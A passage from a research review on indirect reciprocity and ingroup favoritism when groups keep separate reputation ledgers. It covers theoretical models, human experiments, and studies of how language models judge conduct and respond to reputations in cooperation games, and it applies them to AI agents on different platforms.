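Agents can avoid much of the damage by dealing mostly with their own group, which Kessinger and colleagues call insularity. An insular agent meets outsiders less often but is no more inclined to help members. In their model, possible meetings within a group always take place, while those between groups take place with probability ω (omega), so the share of dealings inside the group is θ = 1/[1 + ω(M − 1)].

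Insularity raises average reputations, because agents act more often toward recipients about whom their own ledger is right. It also exposes defectors to the one group that reliably punishes them. Putting θ into Nakamura and Masuda's condition gives these values for five groups under stern judging, again with very rare errors:

| ω | Dealings inside the group | b/c needed to keep out defectors | Requests granted | Acts of help across groups, per 100 possible meetings |
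|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3.00 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.40 | 67% | 20 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 1.98 | 73% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 1.38 | 86% | 4 |

At b = 2 and c = 1, defectors eliminate all cooperation in five groups that mix freely. Cooperation can survive if ω falls to about 0.3, but then more than two thirds of possible interactions between groups never happen. The share of requests granted rises as ω falls only because agents make fewer requests to outsiders, who tend to refuse them. Help within groups stays at 20 acts per 100 possible meetings throughout.

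Under stern judging, the ingroup bias ρ stays near one half at every ω, so it doesn't reflect this loss. Two platforms could stop dealing with each other almost entirely without changing ρ.

Whether a group benefits from insularity depends on how missed meetings are counted. Kessinger and colleagues average payoffs over only the meetings that take place, so a missed meeting doesn't lower the average. They point out that the result reverses if missed meetings count as zero, because a group then earns more by dealing with outsiders more. Leaving missed meetings out suits an agent that can easily find another partner in its own group, while counting them as zero suits one that needs a service only outsiders offer.

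With the first way of counting, agents that are slightly more insular than the rest earn more and spread if dealings inside and between groups are equally valuable. This holds under every rule where group membership affects payoffs. Insularity stops spreading only if outsiders offer something better. Under stern judging with three or more groups and no failed deliveries, the net gain b − c from outside help must be about twice that from inside help, because outsiders are listed as good only half as often as members. Under simple standing, a much smaller advantage is enough.

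In earlier work cited in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026), agents judged others by a group-level reputation instead of individual records. This practice could also spread even when it reduced cooperation overall.

### When members of a group disagree

Stern judging does well in these contests because all members of a group consult one ledger. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, instead studied agents that each keep their own list. They tested all sixteen rules that use the donor's act and the recipient's reputation against one another. Stern judging was never stable, because under it every agent, even one that never helped, was recorded as good half the time. Simple standing could be stable. With a 10% error rate, it was stable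 at b/c = 3 but not at 1.1 or 20, and the range of stable ratios widened as errors became rarer.

Nakamura and Masuda had concluded that discriminators are unstable under both rules when information is fully private. For simple standing, their mean-field approximation explains part of the difference from Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result. The two studies also consider different newcomers. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's most generous newcomers judge everybody good but still make errors, so they occasionally refuse to help someone, which an unconditional helper never does.

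Agents may also exchange opinions without fully agreeing. In *Gossip Agents* (2026), simulated learning agents formed opinions from what they saw nearby and averaged them with their neighbors' opinions. How far opinions spread had little effect on average cooperation, although sharing them with the whole population made payoffs less equal. This does not show that dividing reputations does little harm, because the agents' rewards depended directly on their reputations, and because averaging pulls opinions together, whereas group ledgers drift apart.

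Murase and Hilbe tested the widest range of rules. They included rules that also consider the donor's previous reputation, and combined them with every way of acting on the donor's and recipient's reputations, which gave 2,080 distinct strategies. To compare them all in populations of 50 agents, they ran about 550 million simulations of a million donation games each.

In a single population, cooperation stayed below 20%. Some cooperative strategies could displace defectors, but unconditional helpers earned almost the same and drifted in, and defectors then displaced the helpers. When Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups of 50, nearly full cooperation evolved over a wide range of benefits and error rates. Agents mostly copied members of their own group and only occasionally outsiders. A few groups of defectors always survived and kept unconditional helpers from taking over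 the rest of the population.

Murase and Hilbe's groups differ from those of Kessinger and colleagues, who found that groups undermine cooperation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In Murase and Hilbe's model, agents play only with members of their own group, and each agent keeps a private list. Group membership affects whom agents copy but not whom they choose to help. The model shows how cooperation can arise inside completely insular groups, but it can't produce favoritism because no agent ever receives a request from an outsider.

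Murase and Hilbe's simulations do bear on which rule agents would end up with. The most successful one, which they call L1, always approves of help and condemns every refusal except a good donor's refusal to help a bad recipient. Defectors with a bad reputation therefore can't restore it by refusing each other, as they can under simple standing. Stern judging failed in these simulations, and Murase and Hilbe attribute its success elsewhere to the assumption that group members agree perfectly.

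If L1 came to be used with separate ledgers, it would probably produce much less favoritism than stern judging. Because helping always earns a good reputation under L1, most mismatches between ledgers should disappear, as they do under simple standing. Testing this would require a model in which agents using L1 also deal with outsiders.

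## How do human groups come to favor their own?

Agents in Nakamura and Masuda's model never learn who belongs to which group. People usually know, and most explanations of human favoritism assume that they do. People may hold outsiders to a different standard, give them all one shared reputation, or expect no reward for helping them. Any of these could also lead AI agents to help others on their own platform more than those on another, so favoritism alone doesn't show that separate ledgers are the cause.

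### Judging outsiders by their group

In Masuda's model, a donor sees the personal reputation of each fellow group member, but only a single shared reputation for everyone in an outside group. This reflects what social psychologists call outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to think outsiders resemble one another more than they do.

Suppose an agent on platform A receives a request from platform B. It looks up B's mark and then helps or refuses. A's own observers update that agent's personal reputation, while observers elsewhere update A's mark. Dealings inside A change only personal reputations. Because everybody sees the same marks, observers never disagree about a recipient, whereas they do when ledgers are separate.

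The model allows double standards because it contains three kinds of judgment. Observers in group A judge how members treat one another and how members treat outsiders, and outside observers judge how A's members treat outsiders. Masuda let each kind of judgment follow any of sixteen possible rules and let donors treat members and outsiders differently, which gives 65,536 combinations. Under one of Masuda's two tests of stability, 270 of these produced complete cooperation inside groups and were stable against both single deviators and deviating groups. The table sorts the 270 by outcome and shows average gains when b = 3, c = 1 and 60% of interactions are inside the group.

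| Outcome | What donors do with outsiders | How observers judge a refusal to help an outsider | Outsiders helped | ρ | Average gain | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Help if the group's mark is good | Outside observers condemn it only if the outsider's group has a good mark | Always | 0 | 2.0 | 18 |
| Partial favoritism | Help if the group's mark is good | A's observers accept it if the outsider's group has a bad mark; outside observers always condemn it | Half the time | 1/2 | 1.6 | 12 |
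| Complete favoritism | Always refuse | A's observers approve | Never | 1 | 1.2 | 240 |

Partial favoritism needs a double standard only in judgment. Outside observers blame A for a refusal even when the refused platform has a bad mark. Apart from errors, A's mark therefore copies the mark of whichever platform its members last dealt with, and over time the errors leave it good half the time. Complete favoritism needs a double standard in action as well, because donors refuse all outsiders but still help good members. (The 240 combinations don't make complete favoritism the likeliest outcome. Masuda's analysis is static and leaves open which outcome a population would reach.)

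If all three kinds of judgment follow the same rule, whether simple standing or stern judging, only full cooperation is stable. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, by contrast, outsiders may get help only half the time even when everyone follows stern judging. A single standard prevents favoritism when everyone sees the same marks, but not when each group keeps its own ledger.

Both models can therefore produce a bias of about one half, but they differ in which of platform B's agents are refused help. In Masuda's model, B's agents share one reputation, so at any given moment agents from other platforms help all of them or none. With separate ledgers under stern judging, A's ledger lists about half of B's agents as bad. A third platform's ledger also lists about half, but the two halves overlap no more than they would by chance.

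A bias close to 1 would point toward a double standard, since Nakamura and Masuda found only partial favoritism without one. This doesn't hold when the groups themselves form out of disagreement, as the two camps did in Oishi and colleagues' error-free model. Gross and De Dreu (2019) found a similar split through a different mechanism in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*. Their simulated agents had no group labels. They asked others for opinions and weighed each opinion by how well they got on with the agent who gave it, so they turned against their friends' enemies and befriended their enemies' enemies. In 93% of runs, the population split into two groups that cooperated internally and refused each other. An observer who hadn't seen the groups form might well mistake them for the cause of the refusals.

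Some field evidence suggests that people apply double standards. Masuda cites an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which third parties could punish someone for treating another person badly. They punished members of their own community more than outsiders, and even more if the victim was also a member. That fits a population that takes conduct inside the group more seriously. But the experiment's main finding was that people punished most when the victim came from their own group, and Masuda concedes that the model doesn't explain this.

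Judging dealings within and between groups by different rules doesn't always lead to favoritism. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied a population with 90% of agents in one group and 10% in the other. Reputations were individual and public, but both the rule of judgment and the agents' behavior could depend on whether donor and recipient shared a group. Under some uneven rules, the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. Under other uneven rules, agents ignored groups and nearly everyone cooperated. The rules that did best on both cooperation and equality of payoffs used simple standing or stern judging within groups, and either of the two, not necessarily the same one, between groups.

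Smit and Santos then had 50 agents learn by trial and error. Several of the promising rules no longer led reliably to fair cooperation, but stern judging still came close to its theoretical level when help was worth ten times what the helper gave up. So stern judging, which creates the most favoritism when groups keep separate ledgers, is one of the best rules when reputations are public.

Masuda assumes that agents judge outsiders by their group. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, Stewart and Raihani (2023) asked when doing so benefits the one judging. Each person in their model remembers a small circle of acquaintances individually, which takes mental effort. When they meet someone outside that circle, they act according to how members of that person's group have treated them on average. They don't use third parties' opinions, so this is tit-for-tat with a whole group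 rather than indirect reciprocity.

Such cooperation breaks down easily in large groups, because one person's refusal barely changes the average. When help was worth 20 times what the helper gave up, a positive stereotype (people help members of the group more often than not) could last if a person dealt with up to about 50 members. When it was worth five times as much, the limit was about ten. People also tended to underestimate how willing the other group was to help, even when their stereotype was positive. A sudden drop in the benefits of cooperation could turn the stereotype negative.

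Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) found in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* that group reputations can lead to more or less cooperation than individual reputations, depending on how widely reputations are shared.

### Expecting reputation to count only inside the group

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, bounded generalized reciprocity. According to the review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015), the theory holds that people trust fellow members to cooperate, want a good reputation among them, and expect help to come back from members other than the ones they helped. This is indirect reciprocity that people assume operates only within the group, and it requires no dislike of outsiders. Yamagishi and colleagues consider it a sensible default because ruining one's reputation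 by mistake is worse than missing a chance to take advantage of someone.

To test this, researchers divide strangers into minimal groups by something trivial, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, so that the groups have no history and nothing at stake. They then compare common knowledge, where both partners know each other's group, with unilateral knowledge, where only the person deciding knows the other's group. People who simply like their own group should favor it in both conditions, but people who care about their reputation should favor it only under common knowledge, because a partner who doesn't know they share a group has no reason to expect special treatment.

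*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version from 1997, in which Jin and Yamagishi had people play a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players decides whether to help the other. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, switched to the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Dictators, who need not fear that a partner will exploit them, favored their own group only under common knowledge. A rival theory, built on fear and greed, had predicted that they would also do so under unilateral knowledge.

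*A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015) found the same pattern among 92 non-students. Each played one prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group and one with an outsider. Those who worried more about what others thought of them showed more favoritism.

The effects are modest on average. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu's (2014) meta-analysis, *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled the experiments and measured the gap between how people treated members and outsiders in standard deviations (d). The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen decision about a member is more generous than one about an outsider, assuming generosity follows a bell curve.

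| Experiments | d | Chance that the member gets more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 | 59% |
| Partners don't depend on each other (such as dictator games) | 0.19 | 55% |
| Partners depend on each other (such as prisoner's dilemmas) | 0.42 | 62% |

Favoritism was also stronger when group membership was common knowledge than when only one partner knew the other's group. Both differences fit Yamagishi's account. Balliet and colleagues also found that the favoritism came more from generosity toward members than from hostility toward outsiders.

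The evidence for the part about reputation is weaker than the evidence for the part about trust. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review both in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. Experiments have consistently found that people expect more cooperation from fellow members. In one experiment, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous toward members but not toward outsiders, as Yamagishi's account predicts. But a later study failed to reproduce the link between favoritism and worry about reputation, and in several others a concern for reputation raised cooperation with outsiders as much as with members. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, another review, also cites experiments in which people with a reputation at stake treated both members and outsiders better. If people assumed that their reputation spread only within their group, having it at stake shouldn't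 have made them treat outsiders better.

### What the experiments leave open

These results show that favoritism can arise without separate ledgers, but not whether separate ledgers would cause it. Nakamura and Masuda point out that people in such experiments respond to a cue of group membership, which their model lacks. Most minimal-group experiments also give participants no record of a partner's past, so participants can't have the disagreements about reputation that produce favoritism in the model.

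Nakamura and Masuda suggested using behavioral experiments to measure how ingroup bias depends on the assessment rule. Fourteen years later, no published experiment appears to have done this with separate ledgers, but two recent experiments have covered parts of it.

Tateishi and Imada studied which rule people use to judge donors. They sorted 604 Japanese participants into Klee and Kandinsky groups and had each of them rate 16 donors from 0 to 100. Each donor had either helped or refused to help a recipient with a good or bad record. Donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. Among donors who helped, the recipient's record changed ratings by only about 4 points, and people rated help to a bad recipient as good.

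This is much closer to simple standing than to stern judging, which treats helping someone with a bad reputation as bad. If human groups kept separate ledgers by such a rule, the models would predict only mild favoritism. It might be milder still in practice, because many people seem to ignore the recipient's record. Tateishi and Imada cite an experiment by Ule and colleagues in which conditional cooperators who considered only the donor's act outnumbered those who also considered the recipient by about two to one. The larger group was in effect using image scoring, which produces no favoritism in Nakamura and Masuda's model.

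Participants applied a slight double standard. When a donor had helped, the recipient's record counted for 6 points more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than if both were outsiders. When a donor had refused, group membership made no clear difference. When asked whom they would give money to, participants were more willing to give to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one, which fits none of the theories. Tateishi and Imada have no firm explanation for this result, and it is a reason to be careful about predicting what people do from how they rate others.

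In *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members can prevent the emergence of political segregation*, Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023) varied the labels and the records instead. They placed 1,073 American Democrats and Republicans in 40 networks. In each round, people could send each partner up to 50 units of money, and the experimenters doubled whatever was sent. Everyone could see a score for how much others had recently given. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how much more participants sent to their own party than to the other over the first eight rounds.

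| Party labels | What the score covered | Extra units sent to own party |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | All partners | −0.7 |
| Visible | All partners | 2.6 |
| Visible | Own party only | 5.2 |
| Visible | Each party, as two scores | 1.4 |

The first two rows differ only in the labels, so showing people's parties was enough to create favoritism of a few units. This favoritism doubled when the score left out how people treated the other party, and shrank when that treatment was scored separately.

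By the end, the difference in giving had mostly disappeared under all four arrangements, but in the second and third, the networks had split along party lines. With labels visible and one overall score, a member of the other party needed a score about 18 units higher to be as likely to be offered a new partnership. ρ would not measure this, just as it would not measure insularity.

Participants in Simpson and colleagues' experiment all saw the same scores, whichever party they belonged to. These were image scores, which ignored whether the partners a person helped or refused had been cooperative themselves. The experiment therefore tests party labels well but can't test separate ledgers.

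### A test that separates the causes

An experiment could separate the causes by crossing two choices: whether all participants consult one pooled ledger or each group consults its own, and whether participants can see one another's group. The experimenter would assign people to groups at random, so that neither group really behaves worse. Where labels are hidden, participants would see a partner's entry as good or bad and never learn that there are groups. The accounts then predict these values of ρ:

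| Account | Pooled ledger, hidden labels | Pooled ledger, visible labels | Separate ledgers, hidden labels | Separate ledgers, visible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information, under stern judging | 0 | 0 | About 0.49 | About 0.49 |
| Liking for one's own group, or a negative stereotype of the other | 0 | Positive | 0 | Positive |
| Double standard | 0 | Positive, up to 1 | 0 | Positive, up to 1 |
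| Bounded generalized reciprocity | 0 | Positive but weaker | 0 | Positive |

Separate ledgers with hidden labels are the most informative condition, because only the separate-information account predicts favoritism there. Favoritism with a pooled ledger and visible labels would have to come from one of the other causes. Bounded generalized reciprocity predicts less favoritism with a pooled ledger than with separate ones, provided participants understand that fellow members will see how they treated outsiders. If favoring their own group is an automatic habit, participants may need several rounds to adjust.

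More than one cause could operate at once, and their effects probably wouldn't simply add up. Suppose visible labels lead donors to turn away one in five of the outsiders they would otherwise help. With a pooled ledger, this creates a bias of about 0.20. With separate ledgers under stern judging, donors already refuse half of all outsiders, so the labels would add only about 0.10, not counting the effect of the extra refusals on the ledgers.

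Who writes the entries also matters. A computer can apply stern judging exactly, with a known error rate, but the experiment can then detect double standards only in how donors act. Detecting them in judgment requires participants to write the entries themselves and to see the labels when the donors do. The experimenter then can't control which rule participants use, and Tateishi and Imada's ratings suggest that people wouldn't choose stern judging.

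The size of the experiment needed depends on the choice of rule. If decisions are independent, an experiment would need roughly ten requests from members and ten from outsiders to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.49 at the 5% significance level. Detecting the bias of 0.017 that simple standing produces would take about a thousand of each.

The ledgers also take time to diverge, so a one-shot game would show no bias even if the theory were right. With one error in a hundred, the bias under stern judging takes about 50 acts per participant to approach its final level. Fifty rounds is a long session for human volunteers, but AI agents could play many times that number, and the experimenter could control exactly which labels and entries each agent sees.

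## How do language models judge conduct and act on reputations?

Separate ledgers can produce anything from no favoritism to a bias of 0.49, and the assessment rule accounts for most of the difference. Predicting favoritism between AI agents therefore requires knowing which rule language models apply when they judge conduct. It also requires knowing whether agents act on the reputations they find, because a ledger they ignore can't bias them.

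### Which rule the models apply

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. Each prompt described a donor and a recipient, and included whether the model had earlier judged the recipient good or bad. The donor then helped or refused, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. Varying the wording, names and situation gave 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of the donor's act and the recipient's reputation. The share of "good" answers for each combination describes the model's rule for judging donors.

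The models largely agreed about good recipients. All except Llama 2 7B approved of helping a good recipient in at least 85% of prompts and of refusing one in at most 25%. They disagreed widely about bad recipients. Approval of helping a bad recipient ranged from 27% to 100%, and approval of refusing one ranged from 1% to 84%. The table shows how often six of the models called the donor good.

| Model | Donor refused a good recipient | Donor helped a bad recipient | Donor refused a bad recipient | Nearest rule |
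|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% | None |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

Fifteen of the 21 models approved of helping a bad recipient at least 95% of the time. Nearly all of these fell between image scoring and simple standing, and they differed mainly in how readily they excused a refusal to help. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

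Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 agents who adopted a model's verdicts and copied whichever behavior earned the most. When recipients gained five times what donors gave up and all agents shared one set of reputations, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under rules close to stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's rule therefore produced the most cooperation. When every agent kept a private list of reputations, Llama's rule produced almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule still supported a moderate amount.

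The equations behind the simulation explain the collapse. In a population of discriminators that follows Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts, 98% of entries are good if all agents share one ledger, but only 53% are good if each agent keeps a private list. Neither figure applies directly to group ledgers.

The judgments also depended on things that the theory leaves out. When the recipient asked for something concrete, such as money, and the prompt stated the cost, the models were almost 40% less likely to excuse a donor for refusing a bad recipient than when the request was vague. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted verdicts by up to nearly 10%, and the regional differences were larger when donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions. A language model that sees names may therefore take group membership into account, unlike Nakamura and Masuda's observers.

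Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to call anyone good or bad, especially when the donor had refused to help. A ledger that relied on such a model could lack entries for refusals to help, which are the most important acts to record.

### Newer models, and what the prompt asks for

These models are old now, the latest dating from early 2025. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a three-player game where each player either contributes to a common pool or holds back. The prompt labeled the two acts X and Y to avoid loaded words, and gave all three players' reputations. The model then judged whether one player's act was acceptable, 50 times for each case.

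With only this information, both models' judgments were close to image scoring. The models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, whatever the other players' reputations.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding background to the prompt. One version described what the leading eight rules have in common. Another asked for judgments that would sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and mentioned that withholding help from players with a bad reputation can be acceptable. Both versions moved the models toward stern judging, so they approved less often of contributing alongside bad players and more often of holding back. The change was largest when both of the other players were bad. When only one was, the models seldom accepted holding back.

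That last case matters because, in Wei and colleagues' theory, the most robust rules let a good player hold back as soon as one other player is bad. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation. With separate ledgers, though, this forgiveness has an advantage, because mismatches have fewer ways to spread when judges approve of all help.

These results don't show a return from simple standing to image scoring, because the two studies asked different questions. A contribution to a common pool also benefits any good player in the game, which gives a judge a reason to approve of it that is absent when the only recipient is bad. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have successors now, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the newer models.

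The prompt may matter as much as the model. Pires and colleagues told some models that their verdicts could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximize cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then approved of helping bad recipients in 87% of prompts, up from 62%, and of refusing them in 44%, down from 70%. This moved it toward image scoring, while Wei and colleagues' mention of justified refusals moved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro away from it. A developer who asks a judge model to promote cooperation could get either image scoring or a rule that accepts justified refusals, depending on the rest of the prompt.

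### What these rules imply for separate ledgers

Nobody has measured how far two groups' ledgers diverge when language models write the entries. The figures below are inferences from putting Pires and colleagues' measured verdicts into Nakamura and Masuda's model, with two groups, μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, as before.

The bias depends on how strongly the recipient's reputation affects the judgment of the donor. Let d₁ be the approval rate for helping a good recipient minus the rate for helping a bad one. Let d₂ be the approval rate for refusing a bad recipient minus the rate for refusing a good one. Both are 0 under image scoring and 1 under stern judging. Under simple standing, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1.

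Now let m₁ be the chance that the donor's ledger lists the recipient as good while the other ledger says bad, and m₂ the chance of the reverse. In the first case the donor helps. Its own observer sees help to a good recipient, the other observer sees help to a bad one, and their approval rates differ by d₁. In the reverse case the donor refuses, and the rates differ by d₂. When the ledgers agree about the recipient, both observers apply the same rates. So

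ρ = (1 − 2μ)(m₁d₁ + m₂d₂).

For stern judging this reduces to the earlier formula, since m₁ + m₂ is then simply the chance that the ledgers disagree. For other rules, m₁ and m₂ have to be worked out from the same model, because today's mismatches come from yesterday's verdicts. Doing so gives these values, with pure stern judging for comparison:

| Judge for both ledgers | Good home entries | Good away entries | Predicted ρ |
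|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.984 | 0.977 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.014 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.982 | 0.959 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.983 | 0.921 | 0.062 |
| Pure stern judging | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.490 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the highest predicted bias of the 21 models, but it's only about an eighth of what pure stern judging produces. The recipient's reputation shifts the model's verdicts on help by 73.5 percentage points and its verdicts on refusals by about 80. Roughly a quarter of mismatches are therefore not passed on at each opportunity, which keeps the chains short. The recipient's reputation would have to decide about 96% of verdicts for the bias to reach even half of 0.49.

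(Gemma 2 27B would also produce a low bias, of about 0.01, but for a worse reason. It so rarely approves of any dealing with a bad recipient that most agents end up with bad reputations, and donors would grant only about a fifth of all requests.)

These predictions are uncertain because the approval rates are averages over many situations. A model that approves of helping bad recipients in 27% of prompts might always approve in some situations and never in others. If every request in a marketplace is of the same kind, such as a code check, the model might apply stern judging almost perfectly there, and the bias could be far above 0.06.

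However, two observers that run the same model may make the same mistakes. If both platforms give the model the same description of an act and the same reputation for the recipient, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, then both ledgers receive the same entry, and even a wrong entry doesn't make them diverge. Mismatches would still arise when the platforms word their prompts differently, log different details or miss different events. Halving the rate of these separate mistakes would roughly halve the bias under Llama 3.3 70B's rule, but would only delay it under pure stern judging.

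Llama 3.3 70B's predicted bias falls only slightly, from 0.062 to 0.056, if the two observers make errors independently but otherwise judge identical cases alike.

### When each ledger has a different judge

If platforms use different models to judge conduct, they no longer share a single standard, even if each model treats members and outsiders alike. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B keeps platform A's ledger, Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps platform B's, and an agent refuses to help someone whom both ledgers list as bad. Llama 3.3 70B approves of the refusal in 83% of such cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 14%, so the agent's reputation will often differ between the ledgers, even though both listed the recipient as bad and neither model made an error.

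At the same settings as before, A's agents would grant 98.5% of requests from their own platform and 94.6% of those from B, a bias of about 0.04. B's agents would grant 95.2% of requests from their own platform and 96.0% of those from A, so they would slightly favor outsiders. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts most refusals against the agent that refused, including B's own agents. B's agents end up listing more agents as bad and refusing more often, so they have worse records on both ledgers.

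An investigator who looked only at platform A would see ordinary ingroup favoritism. Comparing both platforms would show that B's agents do worse on each. Separate information can't explain that difference if the groups are otherwise alike and judged by the same rule. A test for the effect of separate ledgers therefore has to use the same judge on both platforms.

### Do agents act on the reputations they find?

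All these predictions assume that the agents are discriminators. Language-model agents respond to reputations, but how strongly they respond depends heavily on the model and on how they learn of the reputation.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports the clearest gains. Its agents played the donation game, and after each encounter the recipient posted a message about the donor to a log that everyone could read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told the agents to pursue their own long-term gain. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs for each model.

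| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The lower figures with gossip are uncertain, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points, but the overall effect is clear. The agents also told partners apart. When one agent always refused to help, the others helped it less as reports about it accumulated. In most cases, the agents also did better than a pair that refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false criticism.

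The form of the record also mattered. When a 1 or 0 replaced the gossip messages, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant. Even with that explanation, several language models cooperated less than they did with gossip. Theoretical models of indirect reciprocity use this kind of good-or-bad entry, so agents may respond less to such entries than to a written review.

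*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. The study compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. On its scale, 0 is what players earn if nobody cooperates and 1 is what they earn if everybody does.

| Arrangement | Average score |
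|---|---|
| A single encounter with no records | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's recent acts | 0.32 |
| The same, plus how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to acts | 0.80 |

Reputation helped, but only about half as much as repeated play. The richer record, which simple standing and stern judging need, did not improve the score. The two scores are within each other's margins of error, so the extra information may not have hurt either.

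The agents' choices suggest that reputation worked poorly because agents punished defection but did little to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet. Their explanations for their choices under reputation didn't mention reciprocity, and 58% mentioned uncertainty about what the other player intended.

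It isn't obvious why the two studies differ so much, but the form of the information is a likelier reason than the length of the games. Agents in *CoopEval* had to interpret raw histories, whereas the gossip messages included a judgment. A ledger with ready-made ratings is more like the gossip log in this respect. Games in *CoopEval* lasted only five rounds on average, which leaves little time for agents to benefit from a good reputation, but Tewolde and colleagues found that making the games longer, or showing more past rounds, tended to reduce cooperation under reputation.

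Models also differ in ways that general capability may not explain. Horibe and Toyokawa's *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* starts from earlier experiments in which cooperation evolved among Claude agents but not among Gemini or GPT-4o agents.

### What a weaker response does to the bias

A discriminator always helps partners its ledger lists as good and never helps those it lists as bad, so the gap between its two rates of helping is 1. An agent that helps good partners only somewhat more often than bad ones will show less favoritism, by an amount that depends on its own gap.

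de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, provide figures for three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Before 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, they told each model that its counterpart was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The models cooperated in 58.5% of rounds with counterparts that had a good reputation and 33.4% with those that had a bad one, a gap of about 0.25. GPT-4o relied on reputation far more heavily than the other two. Newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) based their choices mainly on reputation and on how the counterpart actually played.

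If agents with this gap used separate ledgers under pure stern judging, they would often refuse agents their own ledger lists as good or help agents it lists as bad, and their own observer would record them as bad for it. Only about 62% of home entries would be good, instead of 99%, while away entries would stay at 50%, a difference of 0.12 between members and outsiders. The agents' decisions would differ by only a quarter of that, so ρ would be about 0.03.

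The weak response thus reduces the bias twice, once when agents earn their reputations and again when they act on them, so halving the gap cuts the bias to roughly a quarter. This is again an inference, and it probably underestimates the bias in one-shot dealings, because the models in de Melo and colleagues' experiment could watch their counterpart for 20 rounds, which gave them better evidence than the stated reputation.

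Agents must also care about their own reputations, or the threat of a bad entry won't deter them from refusing. *SODE* (2026) sets out a way to test whether agents respond to a stranger's reputation and whether they care about their own. It varies the stranger's public score, and separately tells agents either that future partners will see their choice or that it will stay anonymous.

### The missing experiment

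No published experiment appears to have given groups of language-model agents separate ledgers under one rule, so the central prediction remains untested for them. The gossip experiments used a single public log. In *CoopEval*, each agent saw its current partner's record, and there were no groups to keep different versions of it. The learning agents in *Gossip Agents* were not language models and had no fixed groups.

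Chen comes closest to testing separate ledgers, using language-model agents with groups, a shared history and individual records. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest favored their own group. So most of the models could put an individual's record ahead of a group label. But the agents could see the labels, and no group kept a ledger that contradicted another's, so the experiment can't show what separate ledgers would do.

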